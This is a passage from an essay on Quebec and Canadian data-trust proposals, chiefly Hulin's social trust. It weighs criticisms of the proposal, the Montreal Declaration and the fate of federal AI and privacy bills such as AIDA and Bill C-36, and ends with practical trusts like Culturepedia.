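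Until there is a public supervisor, a deed could make breaches easier to detect. It could require the trustee to publish each request, his decision and his reasons, and to pay for an auditor whom the settlor does not choose. A patients' association could then go to court with the published record, if the judge accepted that it had an interest in the case. This would not replace a public supervisor, but patients would no longer have to discover breaches on their own.

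### Joining is still an individual choice

People also have to decide whether to join a trust. In *Protection de la vie privée dans le contexte des plateformes en ligne*, an article in the Montreal journal *Lex Electronica*, Albert-Rochette, Lavis and Meunier (2023) object that this decision brings back the problem a trust was supposed to solve, because people would know less than the trustee, just as they know less than the platform. If people cannot give informed consent to a platform's terms, there is little reason to think they can assess a new and abstract legal arrangement, let alone compare several competing trusts.

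Hulin can answer part of this. A trust replaces many decisions with one, and the trustee, unlike a platform, is not allowed to exploit people's ignorance. Patients also know less than their doctors, and can rely on them partly because doctors have duties towards them. But this works only if someone enforces the trustee's duties. Her critics Albert-Rochette and colleagues find it implausible that internet users could spot a trustee's mistakes in complex data transactions. They relied on her 2020 writings and did not discuss her 2021 article, in which she had already conceded much the same.

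They were also writing about platforms such as Facebook, which have collected data for years. A trust could hardly regain control of data that have already spread, or of what companies have inferred from them. This matters less for a hospital or a public insurer that still holds its records and can decide who gets access next.

The objection about other people's data is harder for Hulin to answer. Someone who puts her photographs and messages in a trust also hands over information about friends who never agreed to it, and if she leaves, the trustee may not be able to remove her data without affecting theirs. Hulin's case for collective governance starts from the fact that data about some people reveal things about others, but her trust relies on individual consent, and people who don't join have no say in it.

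Delacroix and Lawrence faced the same difficulty with genetic data. They suggest a family trust, in which a person entrusts her genome for the benefit of her children or other relatives. As beneficiaries, the relatives would have a legal claim that they would lack in Hulin's purpose trust. Delacroix and Lawrence do not claim that this settles every conflict over shared data.

Albert-Rochette and colleagues also doubt that anyone would accept a trustee's personal liability without a share in the profits. They overstate the problem, since Delacroix and Lawrence point out that trustees can be paid, but somebody has to provide the money. If members pay, the trusts that protect privacy best may also be the most expensive. Popular trusts could also crowd out the rest until a few dominated, as a few platforms do now. This is awkward for Hulin, who wants people to have a choice of trusts but also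 wants each trust to be large enough to bargain.

The critics also expect distrust to keep members away. They cite the outcry over the RAMQ's medical data and the federal government's decision in 2020 not to adopt a COVID-19 contact-notification app from the Quebec AI institute Mila, partly because of worries about personal data. The RAMQ proposal did not include a trust, so the outcry shows that people are wary of sharing sensitive data, not that they would reject an independent trustee. The app is a more relevant example because its designers had planned for an independent non-profit data trust to manage the data. But the government rejected the app before anyone could see whether such a trust would reassure the public.

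Albert-Rochette and colleagues would rather place a duty of loyalty on the platforms themselves, which would protect users without asking them to join anything. They admit that platforms would have to change their business profoundly and would resist. Delacroix and Lawrence reject a similar proposal. They compare such a company to a doctor who profits from the drugs she prescribes, arguing that it cannot be loyal to its users while it maximises the value of their data for its shareholders.

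## Where do the proposals stand in Quebec and Canadian AI policy and practice?

Governments in Canada took an interest in data trusts before Hulin published her main article on them. Leblanc (2021) notes in *Gouvernance des données* that the federal government recommended such trusts in 2019 and that the idea was also circulating in Quebec's economy ministry. This interest has led to studies, guides and at least one trust with trustees in office. But creating the public supervisor that Hulin considers necessary would require legislation, and legislators have concentrated on privacy and AI in general.

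### A research chair on data for the general interest

Hulin held the Social Justice and AI Chair, which hosts one researcher at a time, until 2024. Kate Crawford and Karine Gentelet held it before her. The chair's partners are the Abeona Foundation, the École normale supérieure in Paris (ENS-PSL), Université Laval and OBVIA, a Quebec research observatory on the effects of AI and digital technology on society. Hulin's curriculum vitae lists funding of 95,000 Canadian dollars for research and 15,000 for travel. Her project treated data sharing as a way to advance social justice and studied how to govern data in the general interest.

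Besides trusts, the chair held talks and published posts on the planned European health data space, health data platforms, and the difference between the public interest and the general interest. In her foreword to the proceedings by Burgun and colleagues, Hulin explains that health is a hard case because medical data are among the most private facts about a person but are also essential to the health of the whole population. People therefore want the strongest protection for the data that researchers most want to reuse.

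In 2023 Hulin wrote about the same problem with Émilie Guiraud, Justin Lawarée and Lyse Langlois, OBVIA's director, in a special issue of the journal *Éthique publique* on AI in health. Their article covers sharing and pooling health data, with the goal of responsible social innovation.

At a Paris colloquium, Hulin said that jurists "cannot do without ethics" when they deal with health data. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported the remark and contrasted France's centralised system with Quebec's mixture of university and hospital projects, to which the government has recently been adding its own platforms. Hulin's idea of a separate deed for each pool of data suits local projects better than government platforms, where a statute can set many of the terms that a deed would otherwise set.

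### The Montreal Declaration and the trustee's duties

Quebec already had a well-known set of ethical principles for AI. In December 2018 the Université de Montréal published the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, after consulting several hundred members of the public and experts. It contains ten principles, and people and organisations can sign it voluntarily. Under the privacy principle, people should have extensive control over how others collect, use and spread their personal data. Under the principle of democratic participation, AI systems should be understandable and subject to public scrutiny, debate and control. Under the responsibility principle, only human beings can be held responsible for decisions, even when they follow an AI system's recommendation.

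The Declaration and OBVIA have people in common. Langlois and the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure both sat on the committee that drafted the Declaration. Hulin, however, does not mention the Declaration in her foreword or in her two 2023 magazine articles on AI legislation, and no publication title in her curriculum vitae names it. Any match between its principles and the rules of a Quebec trust should therefore not be attributed to her, though others can draw the comparison.

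The proposals match the Declaration fairly closely on privacy. If a hospital that has signed the Declaration gives patients' scans to an insurer, the patients can accuse it of breaking its word, but they need some other law to stop it. If the hospital had put its rights over the scans in a trust for medical research, the trustee would have to refuse the insurer, and a court could enforce that duty.

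The Declaration and trust law match less closely on responsibility. Both make an identifiable person answerable, but the Declaration concerns decisions that people make with the help of AI, such as a doctor's diagnosis. A trustee answers for how he manages the data and has no part in how the doctor uses the finished model.

The voluntary Declaration sets a higher standard for participation than the binding civil code. It calls for democratic control, whereas the code lets a company and its lawyers write a trust deed without consulting anyone else. And if a trust has no beneficiaries and nobody else is well placed to enforce the trustee's duties, the trustee may in practice be about as free as a company that has signed a voluntary declaration.

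Writing in 2023 for the IRPP, a Canadian policy institute, Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel argued that ethical principles need to be backed by law. They counted nearly a hundred non-binding codes that large AI companies had adopted in five years, almost all with the same principles, and cited studies that found little effect on practice. They compared AI with medicine, where "respect the patient's autonomy" would also be vague on its own. Doctors know what it requires because they have detailed rules on consent and a professional body that can discipline them. Without such rules, AI companies can interpret the principles in their own favour or use them to persuade the public that no law is needed, which Maclure and Morin-Martel call "ethical laundering".

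Maclure and Morin-Martel criticize codes that companies write for themselves, so their complaint applies only partly to the Declaration, which came out of a university and a public consultation. A company could still sign it to improve its image. The medical comparison supports Hulin's case, since a good trust deed also turns a vague principle into a list of permitted uses. But Maclure and Morin-Martel want rules for the whole industry, and a trust binds only those who set it up or accept its terms.

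### The call for an AI law

Hulin wanted rules for the industry too. In September 2023 she and Céline Castets-Renard published two articles in the same magazine series as Maclure and Morin-Martel. In the first, for Policy Options, they argue that privacy statutes, criminal law, copyright and civil liability already apply to AI, but that these laws are scattered between federal and provincial governments and often apply only after harm has occurred. Someone who suspects that an algorithm discriminated against her may be unable to prove it because she cannot see how it works, and she may not know which of the companies that built, adapted and supplied it to sue. Canada's Charter of Rights does not help against a private company, although Quebec's own charter can. Hulin and Castets-Renard therefore recommend a comprehensive law with duties at every stage, from design and training to final use.

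In their second Policy Options article, Hulin and Castets-Renard examine the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the third part of Bill C-27, which the federal government introduced in June 2022. AIDA would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, with fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue. Hulin and Castets-Renard saw some merit in its flexibility. They objected that it left the definition of "high-impact" largely to later regulations, which gave the executive a great deal of power, and that only experts were debating the bill. They wanted the act itself to set the criteria for "high-impact" systems, and they called for a public debate and talks between Ottawa and the provinces.

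They also pointed out that AIDA did not cover federal institutions and, for constitutional reasons, applied only to private companies engaged in international or interprovincial trade. If Quebec's public health insurer, Hulin's leading example, had used its records to build an AI system for its own purposes, AIDA would not have applied.

Neither article by Hulin and Castets-Renard mentions data trusts or their need for a public supervisor. The two projects are compatible, since an AI law would impose duties on the makers of a system and a trust would control data that goes into it. Hulin's curriculum vitae does list a consultation on data trusts with the office of the Quebec minister responsible for access to information and privacy.

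Her other contribution to Quebec policy was to *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), which the Quebec Innovation Council published in February 2024. The provincial government had asked the council to lead a public reflection on AI. Hulin contributed to the main text and, with the engineer Sophie Larivière-Mantha, wrote a separate dossier on the governance framework for AI in Quebec. The council's central recommendation was a framework law on AI. Hulin and Castets-Renard had asked for the same thing five months earlier.

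Quebec's use of AI has grown. By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects, an assistant deputy minister told La Presse Canadienne, whose report L'Écho de Laval carried under the headline *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA*. The projects include tools for prediction and for helping officials make decisions. In a 2026 overview, the law firm Osler found that Canada still had no comprehensive AI law and relied on general and sector-specific laws, including Quebec's privacy reform, Law 25. Law 25 contains an enforceable rule on AI that requires organisations to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated.

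### What became of Bill C-27

AIDA never became law. It lapsed with Bill C-27 when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) blame its failure on a series of missed opportunities that delayed it, and note that its promoters tied it closely to economic development. Hulin and Castets-Renard's complaint that the debate stayed among experts points to a similar weakness.

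Another part of the bill came closer to Hulin's work on data. Section 39 of its proposed privacy act would have let companies disclose de-identified personal information without people's knowledge or consent, provided the disclosure had a "socially beneficial purpose" and went to a listed type of recipient, such as a public body, hospital or university. For instance, a phone company could have given a health agency data on people's movements during an epidemic. At a committee hearing transcribed by openparliament.ca, the MP Tony Van Bynen asked whether that purpose was defined precisely enough. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer, replied that she saw real value in being able to use data for good. A consumer advocate, whose testimony is also on openparliament.ca, objected that the government could declare any purpose socially beneficial and that consumers would not know to question it until something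 went wrong.

Hulin's social trust is meant for much the same kind of sharing, but it requires consent and a trustee's approval of each request. Section 39 would have been quicker and produced more complete data, since nobody could opt out. The advocate's objection is close to Hulin's reason for rejecting vague purposes, and it shows that it matters a great deal who defines the general interest.

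The federal government then gave up on a single AI law. Its advisers were divided in February 2026, with industry groups favouring light rules and academics favouring immediate legislation, according to Hemmadi's *Canada's AI task force is split on how to deal with the tech's risks* (2026). The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, had already suggested that he would not revive AIDA as a whole. In the national AI strategy that followed, the government preferred targeted laws, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. One of these is Bill C-34, which would impose safety duties on social media platforms and chatbot services.

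Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026, is the third attempt in six years to replace the federal privacy law for businesses. According to Gowling WLG, it would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, create a new regulator and add rules on automated decisions. Ordinary penalties could reach the greater of 10 million dollars or three per cent of global revenue, and fines for certain offences could be higher. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objects that many of the bill's supposed benefits restate protections more than twenty-five years old, and that the bill does not seriously address the harms of AI. The bill was still before Parliament in September (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*).

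For Hulin's purposes, the most important feature of the bill is that, like the old law, it relies on consent. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes it as "still consent-based". Each person would still decide alone about each organisation, an arrangement Hulin thinks has failed. Bigger fines might, however, make organisations respect those decisions more. The new regulator would enforce the privacy act, not the purposes of trusts. Quebec's own statute governs most businesses within the province, so a Quebec data trust would depend much more on what the province does than on this bill.

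Other provinces are legislating on particular problems. In November 2026 Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*). So far, the result looks more like the fragmented law that Hulin and Castets-Renard criticised in 2023 than the comprehensive law they wanted.

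### From studies to an actual trust

Quebec's civil code already lets people create a data trust, so they don't have to wait for any of this legislation. In a January 2021 study funded by OBVIA and Quebec's research funds, McAdams-Roy and colleagues concluded that the province's trust law was very suitable for managing health data. The law imposes strict duties and provides some means of supervision, and the trustee can add contracts with the laboratories that use the data. If a laboratory misuses the data, the trustee can sue to protect the trust, and a patient who is harmed can also sue for damages.

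The only obstacle McAdams-Roy and colleagues found that might be fatal is that the law does not treat personal data as property. They warn that if a dispute reached court, the judge might find that no trust had ever existed. Patients might then have to rely on ordinary privacy and liability law just when they needed the trustee's special duties. Hulin's distinction between a right and its exercise, published later that year, could overcome this obstacle, but a court would still have to accept it.

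TIESS, the Quebec organisation that supports the social economy, was studying trusts at the same time. It assembled a committee to supervise *Definition and Implementation of Data Trusts in Quebec Civil Law* (Leblanc, 2021), which included Hulin and four people from Open North, a Montreal non-profit that works on data governance. This overview lists avoiding the question of data ownership as one advantage of a trust. Two months earlier, McAdams-Roy and colleagues had called the legal nature of personal data a possibly fatal problem. The two positions can be reconciled. Nobody owns the contents of a Quebec trust, so the founders need not decide who the owner is, but they still have to put in something that the law regards as property.

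Leblanc's fuller study, in November 2021, received funding from the economy ministry, the city of Montreal and a group that develops ways to measure social impact. It covers the organisations that hold the data in more detail than Hulin's article does. These organisations may refuse to pool their data because they compete with one another or fear for their reputation, and many lack the technical skills. A trustee's duty of loyalty may reassure them about misuse, but a small charity would still need someone who can clean up a database.

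By 2024 the work at TIESS had become more practical. With scientific input from Hulin, it published a series of guides, including seven questions to ask before creating a data trust, exercises to help a group write its deed together, and guides to business models, choosing trustees and collective governance. They address several gaps in the civil code, especially the lack of any requirement to involve the people concerned. But founders are free to ignore the guides, so, like the Montreal Declaration, they don't make participation mandatory.

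Hulin's consulting work suggests that a trust is often one option among several. She reviewed legal models for sharing data on antibiotic use in animals, and in 2025 she advised on a possible platform for cultural and government data at Quebec's national library. In France, she joined the data governance working group of Occitanie-Data, a regional project that became a public-interest grouping, a French form of partnership that includes public bodies. Leblanc's overview describes another option, the Swiss cooperative MIDATA. Its members upload personal data, which they can later withdraw, and choose which research projects to support, mostly in health. They also vote on the cooperative's decisions, whereas people in a Quebec trust have a vote only if its founders choose to give them one.

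Culturepedia is the clearest case of a Quebec data trust in operation. It is part of a cultural data-pooling project run by Culture pour tous, a non-profit that promotes public participation in culture. Hulin and TIESS gave an introductory workshop on social trusts with Culture pour tous in October 2021, and Hulin lists herself as a trustee of Culturepedia from 2024 to 2026, during the project's second phase. She records no budget, no other trustees and no results. Culturepedia is therefore good evidence that an organisation can go from a workshop to a trust with trustees, but not yet that pooling data in this way improved anything or that the trustees ever had to refuse a request.

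A cultural data pool is also a weak test of the harder parts of Hulin's proposal. Leblanc distinguishes data that describe a work, such as a film's title and production team, from data about the person who watches it. If theatres pool only the titles, dates and venues of their shows, the trust deed raises no questions about privacy or whether personal information can be property. Ticket buyers' names and habits would raise both questions, but a leaked list of the plays someone has seen would usually do less harm than a leaked medical file. A trust that helps theatres understand their audiences also doesn't have to deal with someone who wants to leave after a developer has trained a model on their records.
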